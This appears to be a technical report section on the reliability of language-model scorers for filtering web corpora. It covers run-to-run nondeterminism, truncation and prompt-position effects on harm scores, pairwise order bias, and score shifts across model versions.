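These small shifts are more likely to affect long outputs. When a fine-tuned Qwen model solved mathematics problems, batching changed about 0.65% of its tokens, but this altered at least one token in 53.8% of its answers, which averaged 119 tokens. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, makes the same point about models that reason at length and describes temperature zero as "near-deterministic".

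An explanation can change without changing the score, however. Badshah and Sajjad got more repeatable verdicts at temperature zero with an explanation than without one. Reasoning gives the model more chances to diverge, but it also tends to leave the final score further from a tie. A developer has to test which effect is stronger for a particular rubric.

### An audit of hosted scorers

The most thorough test of hosted models at temperature zero is *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026). Zhu and Zhang originally wanted to know if a model could predict from a partly finished arithmetic solution whether the final answer would be right. They set minimum levels of repeatability before collecting data, but the scorer never reached them, so they published an audit of the scorer instead.

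In the first version, Alibaba's hosted model Qwen3.7-Plus labeled each solution correct or incorrect by answering "A" or "B". The researchers used the probabilities of the two letters to rank four solutions to each problem, then swapped the letters' meanings and asked again. The probabilities typically changed by only 0.023, but the order of the solutions tended to reverse. The median rank correlation was −0.63, below the required 0.90.

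The model's preference for one letter was about as strong as the information in its answers about the solutions. The preference also differed between correct and incorrect solutions, so subtracting a constant would not have removed it. Probability-weighted scores are vulnerable to this problem because a preference for certain answer tokens changes the weights. The audit didn't test digits, which value scorers usually write instead of letters.

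Zhu and Zhang then asked every question with both meanings and averaged the results. When they repeated these measurements, the probabilities moved by a median of only 0.007, but the rank correlation between the original and repeated orders was 0.40. The solutions were nearly tied, and the typical smallest gap between two solutions' probabilities was less than a billionth. In about 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong.

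The researchers also simulated a version that drew up to 500 yes/no answers per item instead of reading the probabilities. At 500 answers per item, it would have needed 748,000 calls. The median rank correlation was still only 0.57, and none of the 500 simulated experiments reached the required 0.90.

In the last version, the model ranked ten solutions in one reply. A day later, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 of these requests byte for byte and got the same ranking for 78. Half of the other 22 rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent solutions. The top choice stayed the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of pairs of solutions kept their order.

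Exact agreement on a ten-item ranking is a much stricter test than agreement on one score. Ten items form 45 pairs, and a change in the order of any pair counts as a failure. If each pair kept its order 98.6% of the time, independently of the others, only about 53% of the rankings would match exactly. So the 78% figure doesn't mean that 22% of value scores would change on a second run. The audit didn't measure whole-number scores for documents, and its near-tied solutions made changes unusually likely.

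Rankings matched almost as often between days as within a day. The researchers tested this because they first suspected that the provider had changed something overnight. They sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days. The typical share of identical rankings was 80.5% for two rounds on the same day and 80.0% for rounds on different days. A second test over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. One of those five days was less stable, at 78.0%, and the researchers had recorded nothing that would have let them predict it.

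Switching providers didn't solve the problem either.

| Model | Identical rankings, two rounds on the same day |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 77.5% |
| Mistral Small | 74.0% |

Some services return a "fingerprint", a code intended to identify the system that handled a request. The fingerprint didn't predict whether rankings would repeat. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, but about 12% of its rankings did. OpenAI's fingerprint had 19 different values in one day, and GPT-4.1's rankings matched slightly less often when the fingerprints were the same (85.4%) than when they differed (88.4%).

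### Arithmetic that doesn't depend on the batch

Engineers can remove this source of variation by writing kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With such kernels, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers to the Feynman prompt. Producing 1,000 short responses with a smaller model took 42 seconds with these kernels and 26 seconds with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the same approach.

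At those speeds, exact repeatability takes about 60% more computing time. In that extra time, a developer could instead score 60% of the documents again with the standard software, which would show how much their scores vary.

Another option is to use 32-bit arithmetic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that answers at temperature zero changed with the type and number of GPUs and the batch size, and that 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that 32-bit arithmetic takes about twice the memory and computing time. They also tried training a model to make its top choice clearer, which cut the number of changed tokens by 35% but lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 35.9% to 33.1%.

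Batch-independent kernels did not make rankings fully repeatable in the audit. Zhu and Zhang ran an open model with these kernels on their own GPU and sent it the same 100 ranking requests. With no other traffic, 98.7% of rankings matched exactly. With eight other streams of requests running, 89.3% did, which is within or slightly above the range of the hosted services. Both figures exclude badly formatted replies, and counting those as disagreements lowers them to 92.8% and 83.0%.

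It is unclear why the kernels gave perfect repeatability in one test and not in the other. The models, GPUs and software versions may all have differed, and the audit tried only one setup. The audit shows that heavy traffic can cause this much disagreement, but not that traffic is the cause on hosted services. The result under load is more relevant to scoring a web corpus, because a developer with hundreds of millions of pages will keep the GPUs as busy as possible. A repeatability test should therefore run at the same load as the real job.

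### When the setting is missing

Some pipelines run at a high temperature by accident. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined a safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute that uses a language model to give pass or fail verdicts. The program never set the temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1. Over 20 identical runs, some borderline items split almost evenly between pass and fail. Setting the temperature to zero made the verdicts more consistent, but one or two of the seven borderline items still changed verdict between runs, even when the settings allowed only the most probable token.

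Other services don't offer temperature zero. One provider that Zhu and Zhang approached accepted only a temperature of 0.6, and another rejected requests that set a random seed. According to Tamba, Anthropic has dropped the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Unless such a service returns token probabilities, the only way to find out how much a document's score varies is to score the document again.

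## How truncation and position in the prompt move a score

Scoring a document again measures run-to-run noise only if both requests contain the same text in the same layout. Changing the text or the layout can shift the score, and averaging more runs doesn't remove that shift.

### How much of a page the scorer reads

Truncating documents saves computing time because a model has to process the whole prompt before it writes a score. In a speed test by Idahl and colleagues, their 4-billion-parameter model processed about 50,100 prompt tokens per second and wrote 3,900. It processed 27 documents per second, so the average prompt had about 1,860 tokens, roughly 800 of them instructions. Truncating every document to 512 tokens would have removed at least 29% of the prompt tokens.

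Pipelines that rate educational value face the same trade-off. In *MuRating*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare short extracts from web pages and used the results to train a rater for 18 languages. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) scored pages in 35 languages and chose embedding models that accept long documents.

| Pipeline | Task | Text the model reads |
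|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mark text safe or unsafe | Segments of up to about 100 words |
| Chen and colleagues | Compare two pages for educational value | One extract of 256 to 512 tokens from each page |
| Ali and colleagues | Score educational value | Pages averaging 690 tokens |
| Minder and colleagues | Write a reflection on a page | The start of the page, up to 1,920 tokens |
| Idahl and colleagues | Label 18 properties, including content safety | Whole pages, up to about 64,000 tokens |

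The 1,920-token limit applies to the model that writes the reflections, not to the classifier that scores harm. The pages prepared for annotation averaged 1,041 tokens after being cut to that limit. A 512-token extract covers about half of a page that long, so it would miss a one-sentence threat about half the time.

Minder and colleagues deliberately cut most pages further, showing the writer only the text before a randomly chosen insertion point. A reflection on a page that quotes a racist speech may therefore come before the page's criticism of the speech. This works for their purpose because the model in training will also have only that text as context when it reaches the reflection, but a filter needs a rating of the whole page.

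### A page that quotes cruelty before condemning it

In their harm rubric, Maini and colleagues instruct the scorer to consider a text's content, context and tone. They place brief mentions of crimes at level 3 and encouragement of violence at level 4. Often only the surrounding text shows whether a quoted sentence is a mention or an encouragement, so truncation that removes criticism of the quoted sentence can raise a page's score.

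The scores below are invented. The page is a 1,400-token history article that opens with a long quotation from a pamphlet calling for attacks on immigrants. It then describes the violence that followed and ends by condemning the pamphlet's author. The cutoff score is 3.

| Text shown | Three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| Next 512 tokens | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 |
| Last 376 tokens | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 |
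| Whole page | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |

A scorer given only the opening rates the article as severe hate speech. With the run-noise variance of 0.27 used earlier, the difference between two means of three runs each has a typical error of 0.42 points. The mean scores for the opening and the whole page differ by 2.33 points, more than five times that error.

The opposite case is a recipe page with a violent threat in its last comment. Its opening alone would score 0, while the whole page would score 5.

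Maini and colleagues avoided this problem in the pages they rewrote. They asked for an explanation directly before or after every sensitive idea, so that each sentence would be safe when read alone. The score of such a page should depend much less on where it is cut, but few ordinary web pages are written this way.

### What happens when models judge cut text

The nearest evidence on harm comes from chatbot conversations. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested whether classifiers could tell safe exchanges from unsafe ones when they saw either the user's prompt alone or the prompt and the full response. After fine-tuning, their precision on prompts alone was 0.46 to 0.49, so more than half of the exchanges they blocked were safe. A dangerous request followed by a refusal resembles the history article, because the opening looks harmful and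 the rest changes the verdict. However, these classifiers were trained on prompts together with responses, and one trained only on prompts might do better.

The effect of truncation also depends on the scorer. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), several models rated answers from an AI dental hygiene coach, including 365 complete answers and 35 truncated ones. For relevance, Qwen3.8-27B gave the complete answers an average of 0.990 and the truncated ones 0.607, while Granite-4.2-30B gave them 0.992 and 0.979. GPT-6.1 Sol rated the truncated answers slightly higher for completeness, at 0.807 against 0.781.

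All 35 truncated answers came from one small model, so they may have been worse in other ways too. But that can't explain why Qwen's relevance scores fell sharply while Granite's hardly moved, since both scorers rated the same answers. A developer who switches scorers may therefore change how much truncation affects the scores.

Length makes comparisons between truncated and complete texts hard to interpret. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examined 900 answers, 258 of which were cut off by a length limit. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator used for comparison on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, and 20% to 23% of the cut answers, so most of the apparent effect of truncation was an effect of length.

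*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) has the same problem. Models judged code less accurately when the prompt was truncated to fit the context window, but only long prompts are truncated, and long prompts may be harder anyway. The drop in accuracy was smaller for models with larger context windows, which suggests that truncation accounts for some of it.

Developers may not know that their scorer is reading a truncated page. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions about Indian financial rules, reports that its own judging script had undisclosed limits, which cut every question to 600 characters, every reference answer to 300 and every model answer to 500. The researchers removed these limits, sized the input window to the longest item plus a 25% margin, and checked that all 4,128 prompts fitted. Any scoring pipeline could include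 such a check with almost no extra work.

### A paired test for value scores

None of these studies rated the same web pages for values both in full and truncated. A developer could test this on 500 pages of at least 1,500 tokens each, drawn in equal numbers from each score level. The scorer would rate four versions of each page: the full text, the first 512 tokens, the middle 512 and the last 512. Running each version three times would take 6,000 requests, all with the same rubric, prompt layout and model snapshot.

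For each page $d$, the effect of a cut is the difference between two averages:

$$\Delta_d = \bar{X}_{d,\text{whole}} - \bar{X}_{d,\text{cut}}$$

The mean of $\Delta_d$ over all pages is the common shift. Its variance has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\Delta_d) = \sigma_\Delta^2 + \frac{2\sigma_E^2}{k}$$

Here $\sigma_\Delta^2$ is the real variation in the effect from page to page, and the second term is run noise. With a noise variance of 0.27 and three runs, noise contributes 0.18. A total variance above 0.18 would mean that truncation changes some pages' scores more than others, which moving the cutoff can't correct.

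The developer should also count the pages that cross the cutoff in each direction, because opposite changes cancel in the total. The score levels used to choose the pages should come from a separate, earlier run. Otherwise, some pages will be in the high group only because their scores happened to come out high in that run, and the group's whole-page average will be too high.

Another version of the test could tell the scorer that the text is incomplete. Chen and colleagues do this in their prompt and ask the model to infer the context. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, had to revise their prompts because their reflection writers kept mentioning that the text broke off. Models can evidently notice a cut, but it isn't clear whether telling them about it makes their scores more accurate.

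### Scoring several segments

When a page is too long to score at once, a developer can score it in pieces and combine the results. The classifier of Maini and colleagues keeps the highest score of any piece. This works for the recipe page, whose pieces might score 0, 0 and 5, but it gives the history article 4.67, twice the score of the whole page. Averaging the pieces gives the article 2.67, which is much closer to its whole-page score, but gives the recipe page only 1.67, so the page would pass the filter with the threat still in it. No simple rule handles both pages, because scoring pieces separately misses how one passage changes the meaning of another.

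Keeping the highest score also penalises long pages. If each 512-token piece of a harmless page has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a page of three pieces has a 3% chance of at least one, and a 10,000-token page with 20 pieces has an 18% chance.

Scoring a page in pieces uses more tokens because each request repeats the instructions. With 800 tokens of instructions, the history article takes 2,200 tokens in one request and 3,800 in three, or 73% more. A compromise that takes less compute, for pages that fit in the scorer's input, is to score the pieces with a small model and send the whole page to a better one only if a piece reaches the cutoff. The second reading can correct a false alarm like the one on the history article, but it can't catch harm that the small model missed.

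### Order within a pair

Order effects are easiest to measure when a model compares two texts, because researchers can swap the texts and ask again. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, while searching for small training datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. To rate how ordinary the datasets looked, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read two at a time and choose the one that looked more like real training data. Most of the datasets had 150 examples. They randomised the order and repeated 5% of the comparisons with the order reversed.

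The model gave a decisive verdict in both orders for 2,899 pairs. In 41.7% of these, it preferred a different dataset after the swap. Yet the dataset shown first won 53% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected without position bias.

Both figures can be true because verdicts flip in two directions. Let $f$ be the share of pairs in which the first position wins in both orders, and $l$ the share in which the second position wins in both. Together they make up the flips, so $f + l = 0.417$. In the other 58.3% of pairs, the same dataset wins both times, so each position wins once. If the 53% also holds for these pairs, then

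$$f + \frac{0.583}{2} = 0.53$$

which gives $f \approx 0.24$ and $l \approx 0.18$. The judge favoured the first position on about 24% of the pairs and the second on about 18%. These preferences largely cancel, and the remaining difference of 6 points produces the 53% win rate. A developer who looked only at the win rate would miss most of the changed verdicts.

Order may not have caused all of the flips. If order had no effect but the judge picked the same item in a pair only 70% of the time, two verdicts on that pair would still disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Near-ties were also common, because Ye and colleagues matched datasets with similar ratings in a second round. Separating order effects from run noise would require repeated verdicts in the same order as well as in reverse.

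Overall position bias can be large, even in a highly repeatable judge. In the 21-judge audit by Norman and colleagues, one such model favored the same position about 69% of the time.

### From unreliable verdicts to reliable ratings

Ye and colleagues put each dataset through 16 comparisons and combined the verdicts with a Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies some chess ratings. It gives each item a strength $s$ and assumes that

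$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

An added term for position accounts for the general advantage of coming first. The resulting ratings had a typical error of 67 points, while the standard deviation across datasets was 151 to 247 points, depending on the behaviour the datasets were meant to cause. That gives a reliability of 0.82 to 0.92.

By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single comparison would have a reliability of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, though this is approximate because a Bradley–Terry rating isn't a plain average. The estimate shows how ratings can be consistent even though many of the verdicts behind them change when the order does. With random order, a dataset comes first in some comparisons and second in others, so much of the order effect averages out.

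The ratings matched human opinion less well. Machine-learning researchers agreed with the model's choice in 54% of 84 comparisons, disagreed in 23% and called the two datasets equally natural in the rest.

### Randomising or swapping

Showing each pair once in random order costs nothing extra, but every verdict still contains an order effect. Showing each pair in both orders doubles the cost and can remove the effect from each pair. Suppose a judge returns a positive number when it prefers the first text. Its score combines a real preference $d$ for text A with an advantage $b$ for whichever text comes first:

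$$s(A,B) = d + b, \qquad s(B,A) = -d + b$$

Half the difference between the two scores is $d$, and half their sum is $b$. This works even if $b$ differs from pair to pair.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) shows what can go wrong when a test doesn't properly swap the order of the replies. The researchers trained an evaluator to choose the better of two chatbot replies, and the first version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy. But their test always put the better reply first. When they reversed the order, accuracy fell to 19.2%, and with the replies in random order it would have been about 57%.

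In the first version, the researchers checked for order effects by swapping 100 pairs. The scores from the two orders had a correlation of −0.94, which they took as a good sign. But adding the same $b$ to every score doesn't change a correlation, so this check couldn't detect the advantage of coming first, however large it was. The average of $s(A,B) + s(B,A)$ would have revealed the problem, because it should be zero for an unbiased judge.

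Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o give 20 verdicts on each pair of pages, covering both orders, and used the share of verdicts for each page as its preference score. Annotating 300,000 pairs cost $9,740, or about 3 cents a pair. One verdict in each order would be enough to balance the order effect, and the other 18 reduce run noise. All 20 verdicts use the same two extracts, so they can't correct for an extract that doesn't represent its page.

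Chen and colleagues then combined GPT-4o's preferences with those of three existing quality raters and trained a small model on the result. The pipeline uses this model to score each page and keeps the top 10% of pages in each language. Only the training labels require comparisons between pages, since comparing every page in a corpus with others would take far too much computation. The small model reads one page at a time, so its scores can't depend on which of two pages comes first.

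The researchers prefer comparisons to direct scores because direct scores changed more under translation. GPT-4o rated the same English texts and their Arabic or Spanish translations from 1 to 10, many times each. Even the average scores differed between languages, mostly for texts scoring between 3 and 6, while the comparisons stayed much more consistent. However, comparisons show only which of two pages is worse, not whether either is harmful, so a developer building a harm filter still needs some directly scored pages to set a cutoff. This matters less when a developer keeps the best 10% of pages.

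### Layout when scoring one document

Even when a scorer rates one page at a time, its prompt has to put the page and the instructions in some order. Chen and colleagues used two layouts. One puts the page before a question about whether it is informative and free of harmful, racist or sexist content. The other gives the criteria, then the page, then repeats the range of permitted scores. They used the two prompts with different models and different questions, so their results can't show the effect of layout alone.

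The order of the rubric and the page may affect the score because most current language models process text from left to right. A model given the rubric first can pick out relevant passages as it processes the page. If the page comes first, the model processes it without the criteria, although it can still attend to the page when it generates the score. The same paired test that measures truncation can measure this effect by comparing scores from the two layouts instead of scores from whole and cut pages.

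Putting the rubric before the page takes less computation, because serving software can store its work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it for every request that begins the same way. If the 14,000-token annotation prompt of Idahl and colleagues comes first, each 1,000-token page adds only about 1,000 tokens to process. If the page comes first, the software has to process all 15,000.

The order of the answers can matter too. In another test by Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna read one dataset at a time and picked which of eight behaviours it would cause. They repeated this eight times per dataset, shuffling the behaviours each time. The reliability was 0.67 for a single trial and 0.94 for the average of eight, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. These figures include run noise and the effect of shuffling, so they don't show how much the order contributed. Zhu and Zhang found a strong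 letter preference in a hosted model, which suggests that the contribution can be large.

When a scorer picks the main value in a text from a list, a developer can shuffle the options in the same way. The levels of a harm scale have a natural order, so the only sensible alternative is to list them from 5 down to 0.

### Several documents in one prompt

Some developers put several documents in one prompt to avoid repeating the instructions. A mildly offensive page may then look harmless after a violent one. Reiter and colleagues found that putting six tweets in a prompt raised the rate of hate-speech labels in some models and lowered it in others. They compared groups of six with single tweets, so their result doesn't show whether a tweet's position in the group affects its score.

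A developer could measure the effect of position by scoring the same six pages in six prompts, moving each page every time so that it appears once in every position. Repeating this with new groups of pages would separate the effect of position from the effect of particular neighbours. Averaging a page's six scores would also balance out the effect of its position, but it would require scoring each page six times instead of once.

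Shuffling the corpus before forming the groups takes almost no extra compute, and it means pages from the same website don't always appear together. However, each page still gets only one score, from one position and with one set of neighbours.

Putting one document in each request removes both effects. With 800 tokens of instructions and pages of 1,050 tokens, grouping six pages in a request reduces the tokens per page from 1,850 to about 1,180, a saving of 36% if the instructions are processed again for every request. If the instructions come first and the software reuses its work on them, separate requests need only about 1,050 tokens of new processing per page, and most of that saving disappears.

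## How model updates change scores

A model update can change scores even when the text and prompt layout stay the same. Updates are hard to avoid because providers retire old models, and newer ones may be cheaper or more accurate.

Zhu and Zhang found that rankings vary even within one snapshot. They also cite an earlier study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that ChatGPT behaved differently in snapshots released months apart. More recent studies measure how such changes affect scores.

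### What a model name holds fixed

Zhu and Zhang distinguish three levels of control over a model's version.

| What the developer specifies | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A moving name, such as `gemini-flash-latest` | The product line | The weights and everything around them |
| A pinned snapshot, such as `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05` | The weights | The provider's hardware and serving software |
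| Self-hosted weights, with a hash | The weights, plus any software and hardware the developer freezes | The load on the server, which can affect rounding |

A hash is a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, so it shows whether two runs used the same weights.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or can later point to a different one. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` points to the latest dated snapshot of that model. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes `gpt-5.6` as a pointer that sends requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. Zhu and Zhang recommend recording the model name that the service returns with every response, because it can reveal that the requested name now points to a different model or snapshot.

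Providers promise different things about snapshots. Anthropic keeps the weights and configuration of a model ID fixed, but warns that changes to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling software occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Google says only that stable models "usually don't change", and gives two weeks' notice before it moves a "latest" name to a new version. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, wrote that the company never silently changes a model in its API, with one explicit exception, `chatgpt-4o-latest` (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *API Overview* warns that behaviour can change between snapshots, and advises developers to pin a version and run their own tests.

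Pinning also works only while the snapshot exists. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster. The original GPT-5 snapshot, from August 2025, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. The last GPT-4 Turbo snapshots were due to shut down in October 2026, so other researchers can no longer repeat the two-run sentiment test by Rathje and colleagues through OpenAI's standard service.

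### Three ways an update can change scores

The most detailed study of version changes is by Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They describe the score that version $v$ of a scorer gives to document $x$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\left(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\right)$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of assessments on separate criteria. For a harm scorer, the criteria might be insults, extremist beliefs and dangerous instructions. The weights $w_v$ set how much each criterion counts, and the offset $b_v$ makes the scorer stricter or more lenient overall. The increasing function $g_v$ turns the weighted total into a score.

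If only the offset changes, every document's total moves by the same amount and the documents keep their order. Zhang and Yang call this a change of origin. It is the same as the common shift in the earlier variance model, except that the curve may make the shift larger in some parts of the scale than in others.

An update that changes the relative weights of different kinds of content can reverse the order of two documents, which is an interaction between document and model version. If dangerous instructions start to count for more and insults for less, a page of insults may drop below a page of bomb-making advice that it used to outrank.

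The curve can also become almost flat, so that the scorer still returns valid numbers but gives the same score to documents with very different totals. Zhang and Yang call this a loss of resolution.

### Three updates to open models

Zhang and Yang compared three pairs of adjacent versions of open-weight models, which they could freeze completely: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. The models scored research proposals that Zhang and Yang had derived from machine-learning conference submissions with human reviewers' ratings. They scored 48 anchors (12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary proposals) and a separate pool of 300. Both versions in each pair used the same prompt and rubric and a temperature of 0.6.

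The table shows results for 220 pool proposals, or all 300 for Mistral. Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Update | Average shift, in standard deviations | Kendall's tau between versions | Tied pairs | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 26% | 39% |
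| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 86% | 59% |

If the new scores were unrelated to the old ones, about 70% of the documents in the top 30% would be replaced, so Mistral's 59% is not far from what random selection would produce.

Qwen's update mainly shifted scores across the whole scale, by roughly half a point. The new version also separated good proposals from bad ones more clearly, with a gap of 3.17 standard deviations between its average scores for sound and flawed anchors, up from 1.88.

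Gemma's small average shift in scores hid larger changes in opposite directions. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the third they had rated highest. Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as evidence that the update changed how the model ranks proposals. The reversal alone isn't conclusive, because the new version could have lowered weak proposals and raised strong ones by spreading scores further apart, without changing their order. Better evidence is that a straight line from old scores to new ones, even when they fitted it to the whole pool, removed less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed.

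The updated Mistral model gave 93% of the pool the same score, which makes its average shift almost meaningless. It still wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal. When Zhang and Yang prompted it to list defects without giving a score, it listed more for flawed anchors (8.75 on average) than for sound ones (8.0), which the old version had not done. The updated model evidently still detected differences between proposals, but its scores no longer reflected them.

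The collapse depended on the prompt and the type of text. Changing the temperature made no real difference, but rewording the rubric without changing its meaning lowered the share of anchors with the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%. On a set of 48 code reviews, the same version used its scale normally, and only 31% of the reviews got the most common score. A developer therefore can't rely on someone else's test of a new version, or even on a test with a different prompt.

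Zhang and Yang also tested whether the versions disagreed because their factual knowledge differed. They gave both versions of Qwen and of Gemma the same factual notes about each proposal. The gap between versions shrank by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, and the data rule out a reduction of 0.14 or more. Irrelevant notes in the same format had at least as much effect. Zhang and Yang deliberately kept criticism out of the factual notes, which covered few of the known flaws, so expert notes might work better.

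### How much changes without an update

Some turnover in the top 30% would have occurred anyway, because each version scored most proposals only once, with sampling on. Zhang and Yang measured this turnover by having all six models score the pool again.

| Update | Turnover between versions | Between two runs of the old version | Between two runs of the new version | Excess over the average of the two retests |
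|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | about 38% | 24% | 29% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma | about 52% | 24% | 11% | 34.8 points |
| Mistral | about 34% | 38% | 2.7% | 13.8 points |

In this table, the turnover between versions equals the excess plus the average retest figure. It comes from a separate calculation and differs from the 37%, 39% and 59% above, especially for Gemma and Mistral, so subtracting the retest figures from those percentages would give the wrong excess. Ties may explain part of the difference, because the tie-breaking rule decides which of many proposals with equal scores enter the top 30%.

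Run noise alone could produce more than two-thirds of Qwen's turnover, but only about a third of Gemma's. Changes in individual proposals' scores were also less repeatable for Qwen. When Zhang and Yang measured each proposal's change twice, the two measurements correlated at only 0.25 for Qwen, compared with 0.81 for Gemma. Averaging several runs of each version would remove much of Qwen's apparent reordering but little of Gemma's.

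The retest comparison works badly for Mistral. The new version's turnover between runs is only 2.7% because the same rule breaks the same ties every time, so the low figure doesn't show that the scoring is consistent. The old version was so noisy that two of its runs differed more from each other than the two versions did. For Mistral, the concentration of scores on one value is a much better warning sign than turnover.

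### Newer versions of commercial models

Pinned snapshots of commercial models show similar changes. Zhang and Yang had the 5 March 2026 snapshot of GPT-5.4 and the 23 April 2026 snapshot of GPT-5.5 score the same anchors three times each. The average score fell from 5.96 with GPT-5.4 to 5.25 with GPT-5.5, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. GPT-5.5 separated sound from flawed proposals almost as well as GPT-5.4 did.

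The shift was larger on the 220 pool proposals, at 0.73 standard deviations. With a cutoff at 6, the snapshots gave different decisions for 12.5% of the anchors and 32.7% of the pool. The top 30% changed by 27.3% between snapshots, compared with 18.2% between two runs of GPT-5.5. The update affected decisions at a fixed score much more than it affected which proposals ranked highest, as expected when most of the change is a shift in all scores together.

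Newer or stronger models can be more lenient. On the same anchors, DeepSeek V4 Pro was more lenient than the cheaper V4 Flash by 0.42 standard deviations. Switching to a different model family caused even larger changes. Across twelve pairs of open models from different families, 40% to 77% of the documents in the top 30% changed.

An upgrade will not necessarily make a scorer more accurate, either. The July 2026 audit by Yang and colleagues followed two upgrade paths: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2. The table compares the smallest and largest Qwen3 models.

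| Test set | What the judge did | Correct, 1.7B | Correct, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Compared answers designed to mislead judges | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Predicted which answer people preferred | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM | Compared answers on many subjects | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict | Gave each answer one of three grades | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought most of the gain on LLMBar. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only that step produced statistically significant gains, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On the three sets of paired answers, neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. Judge's Verdict, the only set where models graded answers one at a time, is the closest to value scoring. It had 200 examples, so the largest model's lower result could be due to chance.

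As with changes in temperature, accuracy can stay steady while verdicts change, so Yang and colleagues' results don't show that MiniMax users could switch releases without changing individual scores. Larger and newer judges had less position bias. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and about 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models'.

### Why recalibration can't restore a changed order

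Recalibration converts scores from one model version's scale to another's. The developer has both versions score the same documents, fits a curve to the pairs of scores, and uses it to convert the remaining scores. This works in principle if the update changed only the offset or the shape of the rising curve in Zhang and Yang's model.

The reason follows from the formula. Undoing the old curve and subtracting the old offset recovers the weighted total, $w_o^\top z(x) = g_o^{-1}(s_o(x)) - b_o$. If the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a positive number $c$, the new total follows directly, and

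$$s_n(x) = g_n\left(c\left(g_o^{-1}(s_o(x)) - b_o\right) + b_n\right)$$

The right-hand side depends on the document only through its old score, so one rising curve converts every score correctly. If the relative weights change, the old score is no longer enough to determine the new one. In the invented pages below, the old version gives both criteria a weight of 0.5, while the new one gives insults 0.2 and dangerous instructions 0.8.

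| Page | Insults | Dangerous instructions | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

A curve that maps old scores to new ones gives one output for each input, so it can't turn an old score of 2.0 into 0.8 for page A and 3.2 for page B. The best compromise is 2.0, which is off by 1.2 points for both pages. Page C used to score higher than B and now scores much lower, but any rising curve would keep it above B. A falling curve would put B above C, but it would also reverse A and C, whose order hasn't changed. Only rescoring the pages or storing separate scores for each criterion provides the missing information.

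Whole-number scores create a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose two pages have totals of 1.6 and 2.4, which both round to 2. If an update adds 0.3 to each, they become 1.9 and 2.7, which round to 2 and 3. The pages now have different scores even though both totals rose by the same amount. Averaging several runs can help because it preserves some of the difference that rounding hides.

Zhang and Yang tried recalibrating scores by fitting a straight line to 40 anchors. For Qwen, this lowered the average error in predicting the new scores only from 0.83 to 0.81 points. For Gemma, it raised the error from 1.01 to 1.20, so using the old scores unchanged would have been better.

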